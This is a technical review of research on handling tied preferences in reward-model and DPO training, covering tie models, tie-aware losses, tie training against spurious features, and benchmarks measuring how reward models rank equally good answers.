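Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that standard training underestimates how much better one response is than another. They assume that judges follow the Rao–Kupper model but must always pick a winner, and flip a fair coin whenever they would have called a tie. A then wins with probability P(A wins) + ½P(tie). If d is the true difference, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited votes learns

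d̂ = d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))].

The added term has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the difference without reversing it, and two equal responses still get equal rewards. With ν = 3, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.77 and a difference of 3 becomes 2.54. The reduction never exceeds log[(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.51 when ν = 3 and 0.96 when ν = 5.

The formula treats each pair separately, but a reward model has to give each response one score. If three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the formula gives a difference of 0.77 for each neighbouring pair and 1.61 for the first and third. Since 0.77 + 0.77 is 1.54, no set of scores matches all three differences, and the fitted model can only approximate them.

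How much the bias matters also depends on how people produce ties. If the judges follow Davidson's model with ν = 1 instead, A wins the forced choice with probability σ(d/2), so every learned difference is half the true one. This only rescales the reward, so a developer could compensate by halving β. Under the Rao–Kupper model, small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones, so no single change of β would correct them all.

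Liu and colleagues propose a correction for existing data without ties. At each training step, they calculate the bias implied by the current reward difference and subtract it from that difference before computing the loss. As described, this correction appears to work in the wrong direction. The bias is negative when A leads, so subtracting it increases the difference that enters the loss, and a smaller lead in the scores themselves is then enough to fit the same votes.

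The correction raised test accuracy from 53.3 to 60.4 per cent in a very small language model, with ν set to 5. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it cannot show whether the sizes of the score differences became more accurate. In a larger model, the corrected version beat ordinary DPO in 56 per cent of decided comparisons when one language model judged them and 54 per cent when another did.

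Liu and colleagues had no human tie labels either. They used two language models to find pairs with equally good responses in a dataset of over 160,000 human comparisons. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on the model used. They then trained ordinary and tie-aware DPO on mixtures with different shares of tied pairs. The tie-aware policy won more often as the share grew, and did best when every pair was a tie.

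That last comparison gives little evidence about learning from ties. In DPO, a tie label has no effect until other pairs have moved the policy, so training on ties alone should leave the policy unchanged. Ordinary DPO was trained on the winners that people had originally picked from these pairs. The result therefore suggests that learning from those choices made the policy worse, which supports leaving the pairs out as much as it supports modelling them as ties.

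### TODO and human tie labels

Guo and colleagues use the Rao–Kupper formulas in their version of DPO, Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO). They trained two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, treating two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same score. They varied the share of ties from none to 30 per cent. The table shows the models' scores on MT Bench, a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4 marked out of 10.

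| Ties in the data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but it was already ahead when the data contained no ties. That advantage must come from how TODO treats wins. Its loss for a win is −log σ(d − α), so d must be larger by α to reach the same loss as in DPO, and a fixed margin like this can help whether or not the data contain ties. Ties made both methods worse for Mistral. Only Llama 3 gained from some ties, doing best when they made up 20 per cent of the data.

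Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on Chatbot Arena data, in which people declared the ties. When ties made up 17 per cent of the data, TODO's accuracy at picking the winner of new pairs rose from 76.8 to 78.5 per cent, while DPO's fell from 77.5 to 76.3 per cent. On UltraFeedback, adding ties lowered TODO's accuracy from 77.2 to 76.4 per cent. With 1,500 pairs in the UltraFeedback test set, the standard error is about one percentage point, so changes of this size could be due to chance. The result on human ties is promising but needs repeating.

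The UltraFeedback test pairs all had a winner, so this accuracy does not measure whether TODO recognises ties. At its main setting of α = 0.5, TODO would never predict a tie, because a win for one side is always more likely. Even when two responses have equal rewards, they tie with a probability of only 24 per cent, and each wins with a probability of 38 per cent. A larger α would change this, but training became unstable when α was too large. When the UltraFeedback data contained no ties, training already failed at α = 0.8.

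### Graded preferences and ratings

A tie can also be the middle label on a longer scale. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) allows several label values from 0 to 1, where 1 is a full win for response A and 0 is a full win for response B, and trains with the usual cross-entropy loss. A label of 0.75 fits best when A's predicted chance of winning is 75 per cent, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1. A tie is labelled 0.5, which is the half-half label again. These labels record how strong a preference is, but the model still gives a tie no probability of its own.

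*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead applies ordinal regression, a method for predicting ordered categories, to labels from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Six thresholds divide the line of perceived differences into seven intervals, one for each label. The Rao–Kupper model is the simplest symmetric case, with two thresholds at −α and α and three labels. Training fits the thresholds together with the rewards, so nobody has to decide in advance how often equal responses tie.

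If the thresholds lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on each side of zero, two equal responses get the label 0 in 24 per cent of comparisons, −1 or +1 in 39 per cent, and a label for a stronger preference in the remaining 36 per cent. The experiments also allow asymmetric thresholds, which could account for a judge's habit of favouring whichever response comes second. Otherwise, that habit would show up as a reward difference.

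In HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets in these experiments, a label of zero is a rounded average of several forced choices. An ordinal model trained on these labels learns to predict when that average will be close to zero, which is not quite the same as predicting when a person is indifferent.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response its own probabilities for the ratings 1 to 9, taken from a language model's probabilities for the nine digits. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. The two draws can be equal, so the model implies a probability for ties. If both responses have a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of a 7, they tie half the time. If both are certain to get a 7, they always tie, a result that neither the Rao–Kupper nor the Davidson model can predict with a finite ν.

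The training loss doesn't use this ability. It maximises the probability that the preferred response gets a strictly higher rating, so it counts equal ratings as a failure, whereas distributional preference learning counts them as half a win. The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, which removes almost all ties. Suppose one response has a 60 per cent chance of a 7 and another has a 90 per cent chance, and both otherwise get a 6. The most likely rating for both is 7, but their average ratings are 6.6 and 6.9.

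Using the most likely rating as the score would tie these two responses. When the researchers tried this, performance fell by 8.7 to 17.5 per cent, which they attribute mainly to too many ties. Their benchmarks require the model to pick the better response, so even a correct tie would get no credit. The fall shows that whole-number ratings discard real differences in quality, but it doesn't show how many of the ties were justified.

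### Predicting a tie without equal scores

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models give the probability that a judge will declare a tie. At the settings Chen and colleagues used, this probability is only 50 per cent even when two responses have exactly the same reward. Increasing the tie parameter raises it. With ν = 199 in the Rao–Kupper model, responses with equal rewards tie 99 per cent of the time, but responses whose rewards differ by 3 still tie 91 per cent of the time. A response would then need a reward about 10 higher than the other's to win 99 per cent of the time.

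A model with a single ν for the whole dataset also can't distinguish indifferent judges, who always report a tie, from evenly divided ones, who never do. The best-fitting reward difference is zero for both groups, so with ν = 3 the model predicts 50 per cent ties for both. The fitted scores therefore lose information that the tie labels contain. A model could keep that information by learning a separate threshold for each prompt or pair.

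The scores also remain continuous. Training on a tie label pulls two scores together, but very weakly once they are close. In the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3, a reward difference of 0.1 lowers the predicted chance of a tie only from 50 to 49.9 per cent, so the data do little to remove it. Yet a policy trained on these rewards with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 2.7.

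## Can training on tied pairs teach a model what does not matter?

Two equally good responses usually differ in some way, such as length, tone or formatting. A model that learns to score them equally has learned that this difference doesn't matter. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to correct preference training's common fault of rewarding features that merely tend to accompany good answers.

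### How irrelevant features gain weight

Moya and colleagues study log-linear policies, which score each response by a weighted sum of its features and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Some features, such as accuracy, determine how good a response is. The researchers call the rest spurious.

For such a policy, DPO's implicit reward gives a reward difference of

m = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …,

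where Δᵢ is the winner's value on feature i minus the loser's, and wᵢ is β times the change in that feature's weight since the reference policy. The loss is −log σ(m), so DPO amounts to logistic regression on the differences between winners and losers.

Each comparison pushes the weights by (1 − σ(m))Δ. If reward differences stay well below 1, σ(m) is close to ½ + m/4, and the average push is zero when

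Σw = 2μ.

Here μ lists the average difference between winner and loser on each feature, and Σ is the table of average products of these differences.

Suppose that in every pair one response is more accurate by one unit and one is longer by one unit. The more accurate response wins 62.5 per cent of comparisons and the longer one wins 60 per cent, so the average differences are 0.25 and 0.2. The more accurate response is also the longer one in 80 per cent of pairs, which makes the average product of the two differences 0.6. The weights must then satisfy

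w(accuracy) + 0.6 w(length) = 0.5 and 0.6 w(accuracy) + w(length) = 0.4.

The fitted weights are about 0.41 for accuracy and 0.16 for length. The model therefore predicts that the longer of two equally accurate responses will win 54 per cent of the time.

Length can get a nonzero weight in two ways. The first is by predicting the winner directly. If length were unrelated to accuracy but longer responses still won 60 per cent of the time, its weight would be 0.4. The second is through its correlation with accuracy, even if longer responses win exactly half the time. With the same correlation of 0.6, the equations give length a weight of −0.47. Longer responses are usually more accurate, so a model that rewarded accuracy alone would predict that they win more than half the time. The fitted model penalises length to correct for this.

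Moya and colleagues prove that if either condition holds, the best fit gives irrelevant features some weight for almost all values of μ and Σ. The exception is when the two effects cancel exactly. In the example, this happens if longer responses win 57.5 per cent of the time, which is how often they would win if judges cared only about accuracy.

If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model using only relevant features, and the policy can represent all of those features, logistic regression with unlimited data recovers the judges' weights, which are zero for every irrelevant feature. Length keeps a nonzero weight when these conditions don't hold, for example when judges are swayed by length or when length stands in for some part of quality that the policy's features don't capture.

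Stopping training early can also leave some weight on length. At the start of training, the push on each weight is half its feature's average difference, so length gains weight from the first step even if judges ignore it. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, judges looked only at relevant features, and the weights on irrelevant features first overshot and then drifted down.

### Why more comparisons don't help

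With more comparisons, the learned weights get closer to the best fit for the training distribution, but if the best fit rewards length, the model will still reward length. Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance after training into an estimation error and a part caused by the change in conditions. The estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, while the other part doesn't depend on that number. Their bound assumes that features and weights are bounded and that the new comparisons aren't too different from the training data.

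A weight on length does little harm while length predicts quality as it did in training. If longer answers stop being more accurate, the weight adds noise to the model's rankings, and if they become less accurate, it favours worse answers.

Moya and colleagues tested this with neural networks whose inputs mixed the relevant and irrelevant features, so the networks couldn't read either kind directly. When the correlations were reversed, accuracy was about 25 per cent, well below chance, and stayed there as the training set grew.

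### Ties with random winners

In tie training, the developer takes two responses of equal value that differ in irrelevant features, picks the "winner" with a fair coin flip, and adds the pair to the ordinary preference data. The DPO loss function stays the same.

If m is the reward difference between the two responses, the average loss over both possible labels is the half-half loss from earlier, −½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m). Its slope is σ(m) − ½, or ½ tanh(m/2).

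Training changes each weight in proportion to this slope times the difference in that weight's feature, with the sign reversed. The relevant features don't differ, so training on the tie changes only the weights on the irrelevant ones.

When the reward difference m is 1, the loss has a slope of −0.27 for a label that agrees with the model's ranking and 0.73 for one that contradicts it. Because the contradicting label has the larger effect, random labels pull the scores together on average. This pull grows with m but never exceeds ½.

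At m = 0 the two slopes are −½ and ½, so they cancel. A pair that the model scores as equal therefore has no average effect on its training gradient. Including the pair twice, once with each item as the winner, removes the noise from choosing one winner at random.

Like half-half labels in DPO, these ties have an effect only while irrelevant features carry some weight learned from the ordinary comparisons. A developer who knew that length was the problem could instead train on pairs in which a shorter, better response wins, but too many of these would teach the model to penalize length.

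The table shows results for the accuracy and length example when some training pairs are ties that differ by one unit of length.

| Share of ties | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Predicted wins for the longer of two equally accurate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 53.9% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 52.6% |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.06 | 51.5% |
| 75% | 0.48 | 0.03 | 50.7% |

The weight on accuracy rises because the weight on length no longer accounts for preferences that are due to accuracy. Larger differences in length within the tied pairs also help. If the ties differed by three units of length, a 25 per cent share of ties would have the same effect as a 75 per cent share does here.

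Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In the simplest case, if irrelevant features vary five times as much in ties as in ordinary pairs, a dataset with 10 per cent ties should cut the irrelevant weights to at most 64 per cent of their original size, and one with 50 per cent ties should cut them to at most 17 per cent. Simulations with linear models matched the formula.

The proof needs an extra stability assumption. When features are correlated, adding ties changes how the model divides credit among all of them, and a badly chosen set of ties could make the model rely more on irrelevant features overall. The assumption rules this out. But the two responses need not be exactly equal, and the experiments with neural networks and language models used near-ties.

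### Neural networks and hotels

When ties made up a quarter of the data, the neural networks' accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25 to about 70 per cent, while accuracy on data like the training set held steady. The ties made little visible difference in small datasets, where estimation error was still the main problem.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. In training, better hotels tended to have newer buildings, larger lobbies and other features that had no effect on their value. The table gives the model's accuracy when this correlation stayed the same, disappeared or reversed.

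| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

In the last row, the model did better when the correlation reversed than when it disappeared. A model that still slightly favoured large lobbies should do the opposite, so this one may have learned to prefer small lobbies, which would help only in the reversed test. Accuracy with no correlation is the safer measure because a preference for either size would lower it. That accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points.

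### Which ties to add

Some ties are more useful than others, because a tie's effect depends on how far apart the model scores the two responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) proposes two ways to choose them. Both train a model on the ordinary comparisons alone and use it to score a pool of candidate ties. They then add the chosen ties to the ordinary comparisons and train a new model from scratch on the combined data.

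The more thorough method estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much adding it with a small weight would reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features. Reliance is the average squared contribution of those features to reward differences. A tie's influence is proportional to tanh(m/2) times a direction term, which measures whether the tie pushes against the model's current reliance after the rest of the model has adjusted. This term can have the wrong sign, so some ties increase the reliance. For small changes, the influences of different ties add up, so the best set of a given size contains the ties with the largest influence.

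Estimating influence requires gradients and information about the curvature of the loss. A method that needs less computation picks the ties with the largest absolute reward differences, which the developer can compute by running the model on each response. If the differences between tied responses follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as the training data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m tanh(m/2), where m is its absolute reward difference. A tie with a reward difference of 2 then has more than three times the expected influence of one with a difference of 1.

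Moya, Matlia and colleagues tested these predictions in the log-linear experiments by adding one tie at a time to 1,000 ordinary comparisons and refitting the model. The predicted change had the right sign for 99.8 per cent of ties, with an overall error of 4.2 per cent. When they added ties in bulk, 100 ties chosen by reward difference gave about the same accuracy under reversed correlations as 300 chosen at random.

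They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on two tasks, each with 5,000 ordinary comparisons and a pool of 2,000 ties. The first was a new version of the hotel task with seven irrelevant details. They made each tie by copying only those details from another hotel into the better hotel's profile. The second task paired a safe response with an unsafe one, and the safe response was always better. They inserted blue diamond emojis so that the safe response had more of them in about 97.5 per cent of training pairs, and made ties by removing every diamond from a safe response.

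The table shows results averaged over three runs. The last column is the average squared reward difference between responses of equal value, measured on pairs that weren't used in training.

| Task | Ties added | Accuracy, reversed correlation | Accuracy, no correlation | Squared reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 5.12 |
| Hotels | 500 with the largest reward differences | 92.1% | 92.9% | 1.38 |
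| Hotels | all 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 0.48 |
| Emojis | 500 at random | 59.3% | 77.5% | 5.15 |
| Emojis | 500 with the largest reward differences | 68.4% | 81.3% | 2.05 |
| Emojis | all 2,000 | 75.5% | 84.0% | 0.70 |

Without ties, the hotel model was right only 30.5 per cent of the time under reversed correlations, and its squared reward difference was 27.4. Choosing ties by influence did about as well as choosing them by reward difference on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis, so reward difference, which takes less compute, seems good enough here. Selected ties also did better than random ones in a single run with Qwen3-4B, a larger model. With 500 ties, its accuracy on hotels under reversed correlations was 62.6 per cent for ties chosen by reward difference and 27.2 per cent for random ones.

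The models still didn't treat equal responses as tied. Even with all 2,000 ties, the typical reward difference between two hotel profiles of equal value was about 0.7. At β = 0.1, training had therefore shifted the odds between them by a factor of about a thousand, in favor of one or the other.

Adding all 2,000 ties also lowered accuracy on the emoji task, from 96.1 to 92.6 per cent on data like the training set, because the number of diamonds predicted the winner in that data. On hotels, accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent. Near-equal pairs had also lowered DPO's performance in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but the winners of those pairs were chosen by a metric rather than at random.

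Developers might prefer to train an existing model further on ties. This worked better than training from scratch when there were only 100 ties, but worse with all 2,000, when accuracy on hotels under reversed correlations reached only 80.2 per cent. The model was more accurate than before it saw any ties, but the squared difference between its rewards for equal hotels had also risen, to 32.8. Better accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to ignore something.

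### Neutral pairs from other prompts

RRM, another group's method for training robust reward models (ICLR 2025), produces ties with less effort. According to Moya, Matlia and colleagues, it takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them as a tie for the current one. If the prompt asks how vaccines work, a pasta recipe and a summary of a court case are equally useless answers. Nobody has to know which features are irrelevant, and the two responses are likely to differ in many of them at once.

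RRM trains a reward model on these neutral pairs with soft labels, such as half a win for each response. Picking the winner at random has the same effect on average as splitting the win equally, so the methods differ mainly in which responses they pair.

The theory of tie training doesn't cover RRM's pairs because the two responses usually differ in relevant features too. The recipe may be clear and accurate while the court summary is muddled. Treating them as equal could teach a reward model that an answer has to address the question, but it could also reduce the weight it gives to clarity. *Selective Tie Learning* doesn't compare the two kinds of tie experimentally, so it remains unclear which works better.

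### Who decides that two answers are equal?

Tie training requires pairs of equal value, but not a list of irrelevant features. Such pairs were easy to make in the hotel task because the researchers wrote the formula for a hotel's value and knew which details it left out. They are harder to make with real answers, because a longer answer may contain useful detail, so a change in length that doesn't matter for one prompt may matter for another.

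Moya and colleagues suggest three ways to build ties, depending on what the developer knows. If a trained model clearly favours one irrelevant feature, the developer can change that feature directly. If the developer only suspects certain features, such as style or formatting, they can vary each one while keeping the content the same. If they don't suspect any particular feature, they can use pairs from other prompts. Moya and colleagues describe building ties automatically as an open problem and haven't yet tested the method on natural preference data.

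Annotators could also supply ties, but they may call two answers equal because they missed an error in one of them. Selecting the ties with the largest reward differences could make this worse. If the model penalises the error, it will score the two answers far apart, and the rule will favour that pair. This couldn't happen in the hotel and emoji experiments, where the tied pairs differed only in irrelevant details by construction.

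A consistent bias in how annotators judge ties is more serious than an occasional mistake. Suppose annotators think 200 extra words make up for a small factual error. Many of their ties will be between a longer answer with a small error and a shorter one without one. To score these pairs equally, the model must reward length enough to offset the error. Random labels can't remove this bias, because it comes from which pairs the annotators marked as ties.

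In an online discussion of the research, a reader pointed out that developers want good answers but can only observe which answers look good to a fallible judge. The reader suggested finding ties through more careful judgment. Answers that look equally good after close inspection are probably close to equal in quality, but may differ in how they look at a glance.

One of the researchers agreed that tie training can't take a model beyond the best standard available. It can still reduce the weight on features that make an answer look good at a glance, and on other irrelevant features that differ between the tied answers. The researcher also said that tie training addresses models that learn the wrong lesson from good data, rather than data that reward the wrong thing. The reader thought the proposal might make sense but wanted to see a real test before drawing conclusions.

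## How often do reward models rank equally good answers?

Most tests of reward models can't detect when a model strictly ranks two equally good answers, because every test question has one best answer. Two recent efforts measure these spurious rankings directly. One adds questions with several correct answers to a popular benchmark, and the other scores reward models separately on pairs of answers that differ in quality and pairs that don't.

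### Name a color of the rainbow

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on about 1,900 prompts in six categories. In five of these, the model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones. The sixth, called Ties, has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many possible wrong ones. The researchers wrote these prompts with some help from AI models and checked the answers by hand.

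The Ties score combines two tests. A prompt passes the accuracy test if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. It passes the margin test if the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. The accuracy test has a weight of 0.6 and the margin test has a weight of 0.4. The table shows an example with three right answers (red, green and violet) and three wrong ones (brown, pink and grey).

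| Rewards, right answers | Rewards, wrong answers | Gap | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7 | 3, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 8, 7, 6 | 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 8, 7, 6 | 5, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 8, 7, 6 | 7, 1, 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The second model ranks red above green and green above violet for no good reason, but it gets the same score as the first, which ties all three. A prompt passes the margin test if some tolerance is larger than every difference between right answers but small enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the second row, a tolerance of 2.5 meets this condition. Standard training doesn't apply a tolerance, so if a policy were trained to the optimum on these rewards with β = 0.1, the difference of 2 between red and violet would multiply the odds of red over violet by almost 500 million.

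The margin test also gets harder as the number of right answers grows. If their scores were drawn uniformly at random from an interval, two right answers would span a third of it on average, and seven would span three quarters. With only one right answer the spread is zero, so a model that passes the accuracy test also passes the margin test.

Malik and colleagues reported a highest Ties score of 88.3 out of 100, for a reward model they trained from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A much smaller one, trained from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, scored 87.6. A third, trained on the same preference data but from the version of Qwen without instruction training, scored only 71.1.

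They also tested language models as judges. A Ties prompt can have more than 20 answers, according to the benchmark's instructions as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, so these judges have to rate each answer separately. The judges rated answers from 1 to 10 and often gave several the same rating. GPT-4.1 scored 85.4 on Ties and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2, so a judge that can give exact ties won't necessarily score well. A coarse scale can also tie a wrong answer with a right one, which fails both tests.

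Exact ties are rare on *RewardBench 2*. Stanford AIMS Lab's page for the benchmark, which covers 188 models, gives fractional scores to ties, and these make up about 2 per cent of the results.

The Ties category counts for a sixth of the overall RewardBench 2 score. A reward model's Ties score was less closely related than its scores in most other categories to how well it could pick the best of 16 answers to mathematics, coding and other tasks. Malik and colleagues point out that those tasks don't directly test the same skill. Preferring one of two equally good answers for a bad reason also does little harm on those tasks, because the model still picks a good answer.

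### Two separate measures

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, propose measuring mistakes on unequal pairs and mistakes on equal pairs separately. Let u(a) be the true value of answer a and r(a) its reward, and let ε be a tolerance, so that reward differences of ε or less count as ties. Then

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b)),

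specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b)).

Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two unequal answers wins by more than the tolerance. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers tie. Viswanathan and colleagues use the term "oversensitivity" for one minus specificity, the chance that one of two equally good answers is ranked above the other.

With no tolerance, a reward model's accuracy over all pairs is the average of these two measures, weighted by how common unequal and equal pairs are. Suppose 30 per cent of pairs are equal, and a model orders every unequal pair correctly but never gives two answers the same score. Its accuracy is 70 per cent, but it would be 100 per cent on a benchmark without equal pairs.

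### A winner at Wimbledon

Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate the measures with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The table shows the rewards that ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, gave to six correct answers and two wrong ones.

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | men's singles | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | women's singles | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | women's doubles | 0.048 |
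| Hsieh Su-wei | women's doubles | 0.042 |
| Robert Farah | men's doubles | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | men's doubles | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | none | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | none | 0.031 |

There are 12 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. With a tolerance of 0.008, the right answer ranks higher in seven of them, so the discriminative ability is 58 per cent. There are 16 equal pairs, 15 of right answers and one of wrong answers. Only three are within the tolerance (the two women's doubles champions, the two men's doubles champions, and the two wrong answers), so the specificity is 19 per cent.

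Djokovic is arguably a better answer than Cabal, because someone who asks for a Wimbledon winner probably means the singles. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that people's average preferences between such answers should usually be equal, and that any remaining preference reflects personal context, interpretation or bias. That is debatable, but comparing doubles partners avoids the problem because they won the same title together. Skywork V1, another reward model, gave Strýcová a score of −1.7 and her partner Hsieh −8.2. It scored Farah at −19.3, slightly lower than Sock, who won nothing that year and scored −18.8.

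### Perfect order without ties

A reward model can make no mistakes on unequal pairs and still rank almost every equal pair. To prove this, Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the values of answers are whole numbers and that the reward is

r(a) = s × u(a) + d + η(a),

where s is the size of one step in value, d is a constant for the prompt, and η(a) is noise that always stays between −s/2 and s/2. The noise is a fixed property of each answer, such as a bonus for its style, so scoring the answer again won't average it out.

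If answer a is better than answer b, their values differ by at least 1, so a leads by at least s before noise. The two noise terms are each smaller than s/2, so together they reduce this lead by less than s. Answer a therefore always gets the higher reward, and discriminative ability with no tolerance is 100 per cent.

If a and b are equally good, the reward difference is η(a) − η(b), because everything except the noise cancels. When the noise is spread evenly over its range, the two rewards have zero probability of being equal, so specificity with no tolerance is 0 per cent. With s = 10 and d = 0, for example, wrong answers (value 0) score between −5 and 5 and right answers (value 1) score between 5 and 15. The model never scores a wrong answer above a right one, but it still ranks one right answer above the other in every pair.

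A tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. Let ε now be the tolerance in steps, so that ε = 0.1 means a tenth of s. We can picture the noise of two answers as a random point in a square with sides one step long. For equal answers, the points where the rewards differ by more than ε form two triangles in opposite corners. Each has two sides of length 1 − ε, so their total area is (1 − ε)², and the specificity is

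1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε).

For answers one step apart, the better one's margin is at most ε only in a single corner triangle with area ε²/2, so discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2.

| Tolerance, in steps | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59.3% |
| 0.25 | 96.9% | 43.8% | 70.3% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81.3% |
| 2/3 | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% |

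The average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε². Its slope, 1 − (3/2)ε, is zero at a tolerance of ε = 2/3, where the average reaches its maximum of 5/6.

This limit holds only if all the unequal pairs are exactly one step apart, as they are when answers are either right or wrong. Answers two or more steps apart always differ by more than one step in reward, so a tolerance of up to one step never treats them as tied. If only half of the unequal pairs were one step apart, the best average would rise from 83 to 90 per cent.

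The limit also assumes that the noise is as large as the proof allows. Viswanathan and colleagues say spurious preferences are much smaller than differences in true value, but their calculation lets the noise reach half a step in either direction. If the noise never exceeded a quarter of a step, equal answers would always differ by less than half a step and unequal ones by more, so a tolerance of half a step would give 100 per cent on both measures. Such a model would also pass the Ties margin test on every prompt with only right and wrong answers, although without a tolerance it would still rank one answer above the other in every equal pair.

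The appendix to the proof replaces the uniform noise with normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, so the reward model sometimes puts a worse answer first. If a step is ρ times the standard deviation of the noise and the tolerance is ε, discriminative ability is Φ(ρ(1 − ε)/√2) and specificity is 2Φ(ερ/√2) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function. With ρ = 4 and no tolerance, the model orders 99.8 per cent of unequal pairs correctly but still puts one answer above the other in every equal pair. With the best tolerance for ρ = 4, the average of the two measures is about 89 per cent, so 5/6 is not a limit for reward models in general.

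### Measurements on four reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues applied both measures to the Ties prompts, treating all right answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. The researchers first normalised the scores for each prompt, because reward models use different scales, and set the tolerance at 10 per cent of the spread of scores. The table shows the results for the unmodified reward models and their performance on the original Ties tests.

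| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Prompts passing accuracy test | Prompts passing margin test | Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 52.0% | 80.2 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 46.1% | 71.4 |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 83.3% | 44.1% | 67.7 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% | 49.4 |

All four models nearly always put right answers clearly above wrong ones, but they also ranked one answer above the other in 55 to 65 per cent of the equal pairs. The two approaches order the models differently. Skywork V2 had the highest specificity, but its Ties score was almost nine points lower than Skywork V1's, mainly because it more often put a wrong answer above a right one.

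The uniform-noise model predicts similar figures. If answers are either right or wrong and the noise is as large as the proof allows, the scores span about two steps, so 10 per cent of the spread is about 0.2 steps. The formulas then give a discriminative ability of 98 per cent and a specificity of 36 per cent.

The match doesn't extend to other tolerances. Viswanathan and colleagues chose a tolerance of 10 per cent because it gave the unmodified models their best results in most settings. If the noise were uniform, a tolerance of a third of the spread should have produced a much better average. Unless they tried only small tolerances, the noise in real reward models can't be uniform.

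The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures may not describe the newest reward models. Differences in procedure may also affect them, since Malik and colleagues earlier gave ArmoRM a Ties score of 66.3.

### What counts as equal?

The specificity figures include pairs of wrong answers, which are not always equally bad. If a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, "pink" is a better wrong answer than "bicycle" because it is at least a color. A reward model that prefers "pink" loses specificity, although its ranking is reasonable and might help a policy that is still getting most answers wrong. On a prompt with two right answers and five wrong ones, ten of the eleven pairs counted as equal are pairs of wrong answers, so a model that ties the right answers exactly but ranks all the wrong ones would have a specificity of only 9 per cent. Reporting the two kinds of pair separately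 would solve this.

The choice of tolerance also has a large effect. In the earlier example, with rewards of 8, 7 and 6 for the right answers and 3, 1 and 0 for the wrong ones, 10 per cent of the range is 0.8. No two answers are that close, so the specificity is zero, even though the Ties score is perfect. Adding an absurd answer with a reward of −13 increases the range to 21 and the tolerance to 2.1, which ties all three right answers and two pairs of wrong ones. Specificity rises from 0 to 56 per cent, although the reward model hasn't changed.

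Because the tolerance is measured against the spread for each prompt, it also has no fixed relation to how the policy will use the rewards. Many reinforcement-learning methods compare each response's reward with a baseline, such as the average for a batch. If all the responses in a batch are equally good, the reward differences between them may be small compared with the gap to a wrong answer, but they are the only differences the policy can learn from.

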